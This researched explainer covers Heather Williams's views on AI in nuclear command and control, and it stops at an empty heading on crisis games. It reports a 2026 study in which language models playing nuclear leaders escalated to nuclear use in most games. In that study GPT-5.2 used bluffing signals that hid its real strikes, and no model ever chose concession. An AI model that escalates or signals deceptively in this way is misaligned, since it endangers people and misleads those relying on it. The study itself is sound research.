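# Heather Williams on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

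## What is nuclear command and control, and what has Heather Williams written about AI in it?

Heather Williams is a nuclear policy scholar who directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. She expects artificial intelligence to enter nuclear decision-making whether or not leaders plan for it. She thinks that its effect on the risk of nuclear war depends on what people use it for, and that the decision to use a nuclear weapon must stay with a person.

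Williams has never set out all of these views in one place. In *Remaining relevant*, Williams (2020) called emerging technologies "an unavoidable reality in nuclear weapons policy" and wrote that their danger ultimately depends on their application. In evidence to the British Parliament, Favaro and Williams (2021) urged NATO members to commit to keeping a human in the loop "as a matter of priority". Her plainest forecast, in her introduction to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), which she moderated, is that AI will shape how leaders reach nuclear decisions, "whether decision-makers realize it or not". She presented this as "the emerging vision", so it is partly a description of where her field was heading.

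### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. At the CSIS debate, Sarah Mineiro, founder of Tanagra Enterprises, said the American system comprises more than 200 separate defence programmes, from radios to satellites. She divided it into an everyday layer of sensing and communications and a "thin line" that has to keep working through a first strike and the response to it.

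The system is easiest to understand by following one warning through it. Hays (2026) does this in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, using an imagined large-scale attack that grows out of a crisis between NATO and Russia.

Infrared satellites would probably detect the attack first, from the heat of the rockets. Operators then want confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle, in practice the big early-warning radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England. That way, sunlight that causes a false alarm in a heat detector shouldn't also cause one in the second sensor.

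Officials assess a possible attack in a series of scripted conference calls. In the first, they review the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, they convene a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Officials can dismiss a warning at the first stage. In 1979, a training-tape error caused a false alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and officials held a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

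Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. He chooses a prepared strike option or one that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis.

The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once. One route uses aircraft that trail long wire antennas to send very low frequency signals to submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people have to confirm and act independently. Most weapons also have electronic locks as a last barrier. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but land-based missiles can't be recalled once launched.

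All of this has to happen quickly. Mineiro gave the usual figure of 25 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile's flight. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. The president has a fraction of that time to decide, because detection, confirmation, the calls and the transmission of any order take up the rest. The pressure is greatest if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would do this, wait for the first detonations, or wait until the whole attack is over before responding. The shortage of time, which drives much of the interest in AI, therefore depends partly on doctrine as well as on missile flight times.

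The other fixed requirement is the "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Specialists call these two requirements positive and negative control, and measures that strengthen one can weaken the other. An extra lock or a second signature makes unauthorised use harder but adds another point at which a valid order could fail. Hays notes that the designers of the electronic locks deliberately added friction to the process. Warning software has a similar problem, because a stricter filter discards more false alarms but is also more likely to discard the detection of a real missile. An AI tool that improves one kind of control at the expense of the other is not clearly an improvement, even if it is fast.

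### Terms that the argument depends on

Early warning means detecting and assessing a possible missile attack with satellites and radar. Decision support comes later and covers tools that sort information, forecast what an adversary might do or suggest options to a person who then decides. The two can overlap, because a display that ranks incoming alerts by confidence belongs to early warning but also starts to shape the decision.

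Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate. NC3 affects it directly, because a government that expects to lose its command system in the opening minutes of a conflict has a reason to act before that happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and to neglect evidence against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a one-day workshop in Washington in February 2025 at which thirty officials and specialists discussed this bias. They pointed to considerable research on people who follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. They also worried that operators who rely on software will lose the skills they would need if it failed.

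In the narrow sense, having a human in the loop means that only a person's decision can lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. STRATCOM went further in its 2025 statement to Congress, promising to keep a person in the loop wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a president could make the final choice alone, and so satisfy the narrow definition, after software had selected and interpreted everything he saw. If he is also prone to automation bias, he may have less control than he appears to.

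### Rules, learning and language

People use "AI" in this debate for technologies that have little in common. The oldest kind follows rules that programmers wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, describes such systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Nuclear planners have historically favoured them because an engineer can predict and verify what they will do. Hays traces these systems back to SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s, whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. Automated filters in the first missile-warning radars picked possible launches out of cluttered returns, and by the 1970s satellites had software to recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume.

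With machine learning, engineers instead train a model on past sensor data until it can sort new objects into missiles and everything else. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was building such software for the US Space Force. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. A trained model can pick up patterns that no programmer wrote down. But engineers find it harder to explain a given classification, and the model's performance depends on how closely the real event resembles the training examples.

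Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. In NC3, they would most naturally support decisions, for instance by summarising intelligence or drafting options, rather than read radar returns. The workshop participants saw more risk in uses involving generative models, because the generated material could be wrong or could sway the reader.

The distinction matters for reading Williams because most of her relevant work dates from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The AI in her 2020 paper sifts intelligence, spots patterns and anomalies, and predicts how an adversary will respond. These are mostly uses of machine learning, though predicting an adversary's response is also partly decision support.

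### What is in use, and what is only planned

The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that the United States uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to fuse data from multiple command centres for early warning. It judged that the government was "likely exploring" machine learning and deep learning, and found it unclear whether anyone was considering generative AI. The workshop was unclassified, so these are informed outside judgements about a secret system.

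Some evidence suggests that machine learning has come closer to nuclear command and control than "exploring" implies. Mishra and Reiner's machine-learning cases include Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors previously in separate systems. But NORAD also tracks aircraft and cruise missiles, so Pathfinder doesn't establish that machine learning helps judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

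Mineiro went much further at the CSIS debate. She said that AI tools are already used throughout almost all of NC3, including in the certified systems that assess missile attacks. She and the workshop probably differ partly over what counts as AI. She used the definition in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. That would arguably include the plume-recognition software of the 1970s. She counted the use of AI to design computer chips as well. She was also arguing one side of a formal debate. She and the workshop agree that early warning already uses some AI.

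The plans are more ambitious. In the same 2025 statement, STRATCOM said it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to bring them into the nuclear systems architecture. Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI. But Hays wrote that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

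Old equipment is one reason for the delay. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought much of the US system was too old to run modern AI, and saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before the new hardware arrives. They knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI. Congress had included in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 the principle that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, but this gives officials no way to tell whether a particular tool would do so.

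Certification is another obstacle. Before a system becomes part of NC3, it must show, through a formal process with classified rules, that it will perform exactly as intended even under attack. The main infrared warning satellites have passed. The Pentagon is now adding many smaller satellites, whose data may feed into NC3 although nobody has certified them for it. Hays leaves open two questions that look harder than the engineering. He asks how much weight the uncertified data should carry when a certified satellite's alert alone might be enough to wake the president, and how anyone could certify an AI tool that merges data from both kinds of satellite.

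The most concrete recent step came in September 2026. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was seeking software to merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. The unit wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The alerts would carry confidence scores and feed either human analysts or "automated workflows". Bids were due on 24 September, so the tool had not yet been fielded.

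Peck describes it as a missile-defence project and does not mention nuclear command. In practice the two may not stay separate, because the upgraded early-warning radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, and a tool that works well for the first would be an obvious candidate for the second. In mid-November 2026, Agahi still described the existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the data and assessing the threat.

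### Williams's career and her texts on AI

Williams earned her doctorate in war studies at King's College London and taught there until 2022, most recently as a senior lecturer. Earlier, she worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses and Chatham House. In 2018–19 she advised a House of Lords inquiry on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). She held fellowships at MIT and Harvard before moving to CSIS. She sits on the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Affairs, according to CSIS's *Heather Williams* page.

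Arms control and the NPT are her main subjects, and AI in NC3 is a small part of her output. What she has written about it alone amounts to a few passages in papers on the treaty; the fuller arguments have co-authors. The relevant texts, in order:

- July 2020: *Escalation by Tweet*, a King's paper with Alexi Drew, on social media and escalation in nuclear crises.
- August 2020: Williams's *Remaining relevant*, a King's paper on why the NPT must address emerging technologies, with a passage on AI in intelligence analysis.
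- Early 2021: "The Unavoidable Technology", an article in *The Washington Quarterly* with Jessica Cox, then NATO's director of nuclear policy, on how AI can strengthen nuclear stability.
- May 2021: Favaro and Williams's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on technology and British foreign policy, which draws on a survey of 61 experts.
- February 2024: a King's report written after her move to CSIS, in which Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, counts AI among the technologies straining the NPT and cites her argument with Cox in a clause.
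- January 2025: the CSIS debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in NC3, which she moderated without taking a side.

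## How does Williams think AI could make a nuclear crisis safer?

Williams thinks AI could make a nuclear crisis safer mainly by reducing misperception. Leaders in a crisis act on what they believe the other side is doing, and they can be badly wrong. She thinks software that handled intelligence better than people do would make such mistakes less likely and give leaders more time to think.

### The 2020 argument

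In a single passage of her August 2020 paper, Williams argued that AI could help leaders understand an adversary's behaviour better, even during a crisis. Intelligence agencies collect large volumes of data from intercepted signals, human sources and a growing amount of public material. Machine learning can pick out the most important data, find patterns and anomalies in them, and predict how an adversary would respond to a given action. Leaders are then less likely to misread the adversary, and they may have more time to decide.

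For instance, a rival might move its missile launchers out of their bases during a tense week. A model trained on years of satellite images might show that the rival does this every September for an exercise, or that something is different this time.

Williams did not explain where the extra time would come from. She seems to have meant that better intelligence would alert leaders to trouble earlier, before anyone had launched anything. At the CSIS debate, Mineiro argued that AI could save time after a launch. A missile's flight time is fixed, so any minutes that a machine saves in classifying the missile and working out its path give the president more time to decide. Earlier warning could add hours or days, while faster classification and tracking could save only part of a flight that lasts half an hour at most. Neither Williams nor Mineiro estimated how much time AI would save.

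Williams's argument about AI is also limited to the risks of misperception and inadvertent escalation between nuclear powers. She noted that France uses "strategic risk reduction" to mean preventing these, while others include the danger of accidents with the weapons themselves.

Williams offered no test or historical case in support of this mechanism. Just before describing it, she quoted a warning from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that machine learning could speed up warfare and leave leaders with even less time. She did not try to work out which effect would be larger. She asked researchers to look for ways technology could reduce misperception, so it is fairest to treat her mechanism as a hypothesis.

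### The article with Jessica Cox

In *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), Cox and Williams made the case for AI. Williams wrote in her 2024 report that they had suggested in that article that AI could improve situational awareness during crises, meaning leaders' grasp of what is happening around them. She had described a similar benefit in 2020.

Two months after the article came out, Favaro and Williams cited it to Parliament as research on how AI could strengthen international security. They named early warning and verifying arms control agreements as possible uses. AI would need to be more reliable for early warning than for the intelligence analysis in the 2020 paper, because an early-warning error can reach a president within minutes.

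Favaro and Williams argued against the prevailing view in their field, acknowledging that most scholars expected emerging technologies to be destabilising. They also quoted Cox herself as saying that new technologies pose "inherent risks to nuclear deterrence".

### How much a better detector helps

Early warning is the easiest of these uses to quantify. The following example is not Williams's, and its round figures are not estimates of any real system.

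Suppose that sensors pick up 1,000 ambiguous but harmless events a year, and that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. That sounds excellent, but:

- False alerts: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year.
- Real alerts: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 a year.
- Share of alerts that are real: 0.00099 / 1.00099, or about one in a thousand.

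Attacks are so rare that harmless events supply almost all the alerts, even with an accurate detector.

Suppose a second detector with the same error rates has to agree before anyone raises the alarm. If the two make their errors independently, both will wrongly flag the same harmless event only one time in a million. False alerts fall to 0.001 a year. The pair catches 98% of attacks, which gives 0.00098 real alerts a year, so about one alert in two is now real. But the pair misses about 2% of attacks instead of 1%, a trade-off that is another example of the always/never problem.

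Almost all of this improvement depends on the two detectors' errors being independent. If one in a hundred of the first detector's false alerts has a cause that also produces a false alert in the second, the share of alerts that are real drops from one in two to about one in twelve. If one in ten does, the share drops to about one in a hundred.

This is why operators want a second kind of sensor to confirm a warning. Independence is also the first thing to check in any plan to combine sensors with AI. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks may share blind spots, even if one processes infrared data and the other radar. A single model that combines both feeds into one assessment is riskier still, because a flaw in the model can undo the benefit of having two sensors. On these numbers, using AI to clean up each feed separately and comparing the results at the end would be safer.

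Even separate sensor feeds can all be wrong at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher on security and technology, cites the 1979 false alarm caused by a training tape. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so Lin concludes that an AI integrating those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to find the error.

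To match the independent pair, a single detector would need to flag only one harmless event in a million. At 1,000 harmless events a year, that is one false alert every thousand years, so engineers could not confirm the rate from experience and would have to rely on simulations.

The reliability of an alert also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a severe crisis raised the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, an alert from the single detector would be real about one time in eleven. The forecasting that Williams described in 2020 therefore bears on early warning, because a tool that predicts the adversary's next move changes how likely leaders think an attack is before any alert arrives. This would help them dismiss a false alarm if the forecast was good, but make them more likely to believe it if the forecast was bad.

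### No nuclear war to learn from

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued against Mineiro at the CSIS debate. His central objection was that there is no training data for nuclear war. AI systems perform badly in situations unlike those they were trained on, so a tool would probably fail in the crisis the military had bought it for. Years of good performance in peacetime could make this worse because people would come to trust the tool.

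Scharre's example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose screen showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real surprise attack would involve far more missiles and he knew the satellite warning system was new. In terms of the calculation above, he had evidence independent of the sensor. Scharre doubted that an AI would have known to use that evidence.

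The objection is stronger for some jobs than for others. Countries test missiles and launch satellites every year, so engineers have real recordings of rockets in flight, but they have none of a nuclear attack or of the crisis before one. Mineiro accepted that training data were limited. She wanted machines to recognise patterns and calculate flight paths, and people to exercise judgement.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, agrees that warning algorithms would have to learn from simulated attacks, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw. But he thinks many of the concerns assume that governments will behave foolishly. Militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, so they have good reasons not to fully automate early warning. This is a fair reply to the more extreme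 scenarios, but it is less reassuring about ordinary carelessness. Scharre reminded the CSIS audience that six American nuclear missiles went unattended for a day and a half in 2007. An Air Force crew flew them from one side of the country to the other in that time, and nobody noticed that they were missing.

Scharre also objected that AI could add noise. He called buying time for leaders "an admirable goal", but argued that if an algorithm predicts an attack, leaders have to judge the algorithm as well as the crisis. If they don't know whether to trust it, they may end up more confused than before.

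Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after some accidents, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Scharre's worry about a tool that performs well in peacetime belongs to the first stage, and his worry about noise belongs to the second. In the second stage, a system that could have exposed a false alarm does no good because nobody relies on it. Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust might be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

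He presents this as a conceptual model and notes that some technologies never went through a period of hype. Nuclear warning also seems an unusually hard case for the model. Operators can learn from false alarms, but they may never see a real attack, which would show whether the system can detect one. Horowitz says there is no empirical evidence yet to settle whether AI helps or harms stability.

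Scharre had a side to argue in the debate, but outside it his views have been closer to Williams's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published by War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp (2024) wrote that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if governments implemented it properly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on areas such as planning and intelligence analysis and had used AI for both in operations in Iran. Williams wrote about intelligence analysis in 2020, so the mechanism she described could start to influence nuclear decisions without anyone installing AI in NC3.

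### Reading an adversary's intentions

In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, James Johnson (2020), then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, gives the fullest argument that AI decision support would be destabilising. He thinks that calling a tool "support" does little to limit its influence, because software that only helps with surveillance or early warning still shapes what commanders believe when they make larger choices.

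Johnson also considers how AI would interpret signals in a crisis, when a government often tries to show resolve while looking for a way out. Software that pursues a fixed goal might detect the resolve and miss the wish to step back. He expects machines to be particularly unreliable at interpreting attempts to de-escalate. They would also have to interpret signals from the adversary's AI.

Johnson also worries that leaders will think their information is better than it is. Uncertainty about how the other side will react makes leaders careful, he argues, and those who believe software can predict the reaction might take risks they would otherwise avoid. This is his most direct disagreement with Williams, who expects better information to calm a crisis.

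Johnson mentions one historical case that comes close to a test. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to warn its leaders of a coming American first strike. Its data were often biased, and its results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to win by striking first. VRYAN's purpose was much like the one Williams described, and although it did not use modern machine learning, a newer model given the same reports could have reinforced the same fear.

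Johnson also concedes that AI could strengthen the nuclear enterprise, including by reducing false warnings and providing better information in complex situations. He says strategists have overlooked the possibility that AI could give commanders more time. He predicts instability above all if planners come to see AI as a cure for human error, which is fairly close to Williams's view that the danger depends on the application. They differ mainly in what they expect ordinary military use to look like.

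Lin gives a more practical way to divide the question. He considers an AI application less risky if:

- mistakes would cost little;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against clear facts;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Lin's criteria support the first part of Williams's mechanism, sorting intelligence in the weeks before a crisis, fairly well. They give much less support to the last part, predicting an adversary's response, because nobody can check the prediction until the adversary acts, and by then it may be too late to correct a mistake. Lin also says AI is poorly suited to judging intent.

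He also points to a way to reduce the time pressure without AI. A country without vulnerable land-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up such missiles.

Making an adversary more visible may also alarm that adversary. Lin notes that if AI and better sensors could locate missile submarines, the side that could find them might be more likely to attempt a disarming first strike. According to Horowitz, a government that doubts its forces would survive may itself feel pressure to strike first. He is not convinced that such tracking is close, because mobile launchers can move before a strike arrives, and tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors and advances in batteries and electronics. But he also expects the governments least sure of their forces' survival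 to be the most tempted by risky automation. In 2024, Williams warned that emerging technologies could threaten the survival of nuclear arsenals and so drive states to expand theirs. Crisis stability depends on what both sides fear, but her 2020 argument considers only the side that gains the information.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from Williams's former university, provides some experimental evidence relevant to her claim about predicting responses. Three large language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

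On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither could see the other's current choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these options on a scale hidden from the models, with nuclear threats starting at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the affected model that this was an accident.

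At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen an extreme step. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

The forecasts matter most for Williams. They were generally good in the nine games without a deadline. On average, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. In the twelve games with a deadline, the forecasts sometimes failed badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and lost all four of those games against other models. Under a deadline it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight.

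Its opponents did not predict the change. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a wave of nuclear strikes. In another, Gemini noted that the bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike but still predicted only a threat.

Williams suggested that AI could help leaders understand an adversary "even during crises". Payne's results suggest that accuracy in calmer conditions does not reliably predict accuracy under a deadline. Scharre has a similar worry about tools that work in peacetime.

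The study has clear limits. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and there were only 21 games. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the story. The models were also predicting each other rather than human leaders. They worked from descriptions of a crisis, so the games provide little evidence about whether machine learning can find useful patterns in real intelligence. No people played for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis.

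Payne stresses that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He sees them as a tool for exploring how crises develop, provided that researchers first check the models against human behaviour. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, similarly wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, he also opposes any reduction in human involvement in launch decisions. His proposal is close to the forecasting in Williams's 2020 paper. Such forecasting looks much safer as an aid to planning than in a live crisis, because planners have weeks to question a forecast, whereas a wrong one in Payne's deadline games could lose the game on the same turn.

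## Which technologies does Williams think most endanger a nuclear crisis?

Williams thinks the greatest technological danger in a nuclear crisis comes from tools that corrupt or block information, such as deepfakes and false satellite signals. In May 2021, Favaro and Williams told Parliament that these distorting technologies would have the most impact in a crisis and were also the ones Britain and other countries were most likely to develop over the next ten years.

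Much of this danger lies outside NC3. A warning system can work as designed and still mislead a president if someone feeds it false signals. A forged video can bypass the system and reach the president directly, or reach the voters and officials pressing him to act. A government could keep AI out of its own NC3 and still face both problems.

### The 2021 survey

The ranking is based on a survey of 61 experts, which Favaro described in *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021). Favaro is the only named author, but when she presented the findings in a talk that June, she said she had conducted the study with Williams (Favaro 2021).

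The experts considered a hypothetical crisis between Britain and another nuclear power, and scored ten technologies for impact and feasibility. Impact covered whether a technology could help deliver a disarming first strike, weaken NC3, cut the time for decisions or spread misinformation, and whether any defence against it existed. Feasibility covered how far money, training, law, ethics and engineering would hold the technology back in Britain. An algorithm then grouped technologies that had drawn similar answers, and seven of the respondents helped interpret the groups.

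| Cluster | Technology | Impact (out of 5) | Feasibility (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Distort | Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 |
| Compress | Kinetic anti-satellite weapons | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| Compress | AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Compress | Satellites that approach other satellites | 3.58 | 3.29 |
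| Compress | Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Thwart | Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Illuminate | AI for intelligence and surveillance | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| Illuminate | Small surveillance satellites | 2.44 | 4.29 |

"Compress" technologies shorten the time for decisions, "thwart" technologies could blunt a nuclear attack, and "illuminate" technologies give leaders more information.

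These scores don't quite support what Favaro and Williams told Parliament. Kinetic anti-satellite weapons, which destroy a satellite by hitting it, scored highest for impact, and small satellites scored highest for feasibility. The distorting technologies lead only if the two scores are combined. The evidence to Parliament also lists only nine of the ten technologies, leaving out kinetic anti-satellite weapons.

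The five technologies with the highest impact scores are within 0.15 points of each other. Favaro asked experts to score only the technologies they knew well, and they scored 3.8 each on average, so each technology received about 23 scores. She used statistical tests to compare the clusters and found that they differ. That supports the grouping, but it provides little evidence about whether the 0.02-point gap between deepfakes and AI-powered cyber operations is meaningful.

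The impact average also leaves out some of the most relevant answers, on how effective a disarming strike would be and how likely a technology's use was to provoke a nuclear response. Favaro dropped these follow-up questions because they overlapped with an earlier one. Hypersonic missiles scored highest on enabling a first strike or provoking a nuclear response, and on cutting decision time, so someone who cares most about those dangers could reasonably rank them first. Favaro says she chose clusters over a single ranking partly so that policymakers could apply their own weights.

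Williams acknowledges other weaknesses. She recruited through existing professional networks, so the respondents may share a community's assumptions, and experts, too, can fall for hype. The respondents judged the barriers in Britain but not in Russia or China. They scored technologies one at a time, although she expects the worst effects to come from combinations. They answered in January and February 2021 and were judging a hypothetical crisis.

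The ten technologies did not include AI for nuclear early warning or for advising leaders. The closest was AI for intelligence and surveillance, which had the second-lowest impact score. The experts thought it more likely to strengthen NC3 than to weaken it, which fits Williams's hope that AI can aid intelligence. But they also thought that distorting technologies depend partly on it, and Favaro warned that spoofing such a system would leave its users less informed.

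### False and corrupted information

The "distort" cluster combines two threats that work quite differently. Deepfakes deceive people, while satellite spoofing deceives machines.

Favaro and Williams described three ways deepfakes could do harm. They could make the public doubt what it sees. They could embarrass officials with access to secrets, or help someone blackmail them. Or they could get into classified data, so that leaders stop trusting their own intelligence agencies. Favaro thought the last could be especially dangerous, because leaders who assume their sources are compromised might strike blindly, and perhaps first.

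Jamming blocks a satellite's signals, while spoofing replaces them with invented signals or with real ones recorded at another time or place. Favaro considers spoofing more insidious, presumably because an operator can see that a jammed signal is missing but may believe a spoofed one. Some satellites watch for missile launches, so interfering with them could leave a government unsure whether an attack has begun. Spoofed signals could also fool an AI model that merges sensor data for NC3, much as Lin thought the 1979 training tape would have.

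Williams had written about false information the year before, though mainly in connection with social media. In *Escalation by Tweet*, Williams and Drew (2020) described escalation as having become more like a complex web than a ladder, which each side climbs one step at a time, knowing roughly where it stands. In a web, a message meant for voters at home might alarm a foreign government. According to Axios' summary of the argument, *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020), Twitter's "speed, informality and openness" invite misunderstanding. Williams and Drew thought democracies were especially vulnerable to disinformation because of their open societies and free press. They advised leaders to stop tweeting during crises.

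The project behind that paper included two simulations, according to King's College London, and the players in the first were master's students. Their choices are weak evidence of how heads of government behave.

Williams later became more cautious. In a 2023 book, Freedman and Williams examined state information campaigns in four cases: the India-Pakistan crisis of 2019, the US-Iran confrontation of 2020, China's messaging about Covid-19, and Russia's conflict with Ukraine. They wrote that "a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis" and found little evidence that such campaigns influenced crises as much as military and economic power did. Foreign messages rarely changed minds, and campaigns worked best on domestic audiences who already agreed.

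They do not dismiss the risk. A campaign at home can stir up enough nationalism to put pressure on a leader to escalate. They also describe Donald Trump's plan in 2018 to tweet that he was ordering the families of American troops out of South Korea. North Korea would probably have read the tweet as a sign of imminent attack, but someone talked Trump out of sending it. A deepfake detector would not have helped, because the tweet would have been genuine.

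The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a further test. A deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and several Indian news outlets treated it as real. Indian television channels also reported an attack on Karachi's port that never happened. The two governments still agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Williams was right that false material would be easy to produce and would spread during a crisis between nuclear powers. But there is no clear public evidence that it drove either government's military decisions, so the episode fits her 2023 conclusion better than her 2021 ranking.

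The book and the 2025 conflict offer little evidence about spoofed satellites or corrupted intelligence. False information from these sources would reach officials through channels they normally trust, and the public might never learn of it. The case for ranking distortion first is therefore stronger for sensor data than for social media videos, though it still rests on expert judgement.

### Attacks on shared satellites and networks

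Nuclear and conventional forces often use the same satellites and networks, an arrangement known as entanglement. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the main argument about its dangers in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), warning that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten these shared systems, even those in space or far from the likely fighting.

Williams adopted his scenario in 2020. In it, China is fighting a conventional war and launches a cyberattack on an American satellite to disrupt American conventional forces, but the satellite also carries nuclear communications. Washington sees part of its nuclear command system fail and can't tell whether China intended this. Since an enemy planning a nuclear strike might well start by cutting communications, American leaders could decide to launch while they still can.

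Correctly guessing China's intentions would not solve the whole problem. Acton (2019) stresses in *For Better or for Worse* that such an attack would degrade the victim's nuclear command system whatever the attacker intended.

Williams also raised a related danger, which Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University calls the "cybersecurity dilemma". Governments break into foreign networks partly to defend themselves, but a country that discovers a break-in may assume the intruder is preparing an attack. AI could make such break-ins more common. Favaro expected AI to improve phishing emails first, and later to search for weaknesses and write malicious code.

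The survey arguably supports entanglement as the main worry just as well as it supports distortion. Four of the six technologies with the highest impact scores are ways of attacking satellites or networks: kinetic weapons, jamming and spoofing, AI-powered cyber operations, and satellites that approach other satellites. Of these four, the algorithm put only jamming and spoofing in the "distort" cluster. If Favaro had grouped the technologies by target, deepfakes would have looked like the exception.

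### Less time to decide

Faster warfare is the danger Williams has developed least. Beyond the warning she quoted in 2020, most of the detail comes from Favaro's study.

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can often manoeuvre in flight. Cyberattacks can unfold at machine speed, and robots in a swarm coordinate faster than a person can follow. Some of the experts thought hypersonic missiles were overhyped, and ballistic missiles already leave very little time to respond.

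Speed probably matters most when combined with false information. Stanislav Petrov needed time to decide that his screen was wrong, and with less time he might have had to pass the warning on. Favaro identified this combination as potentially very disruptive, but her survey could not measure it.

### Fear for the survival of nuclear forces

In 2024, Williams warned of an arms race driven by fear for the survival of nuclear arsenals. That race would build up over years, and the survey could not have captured the danger because Favaro asked only what would make an existing crisis worse.

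Williams names AI among the technologies that could encourage an arms race, but most of her examples involve missiles. Russia and China are developing hypersonic gliders that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. In August 2021, China sent a glider into orbit and brought it back down towards a target, though she notes this technology was not necessarily new. She gives no case in which AI led a country to expand its arsenal, so her claim about AI is a forecast.

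### The CSIS crisis games

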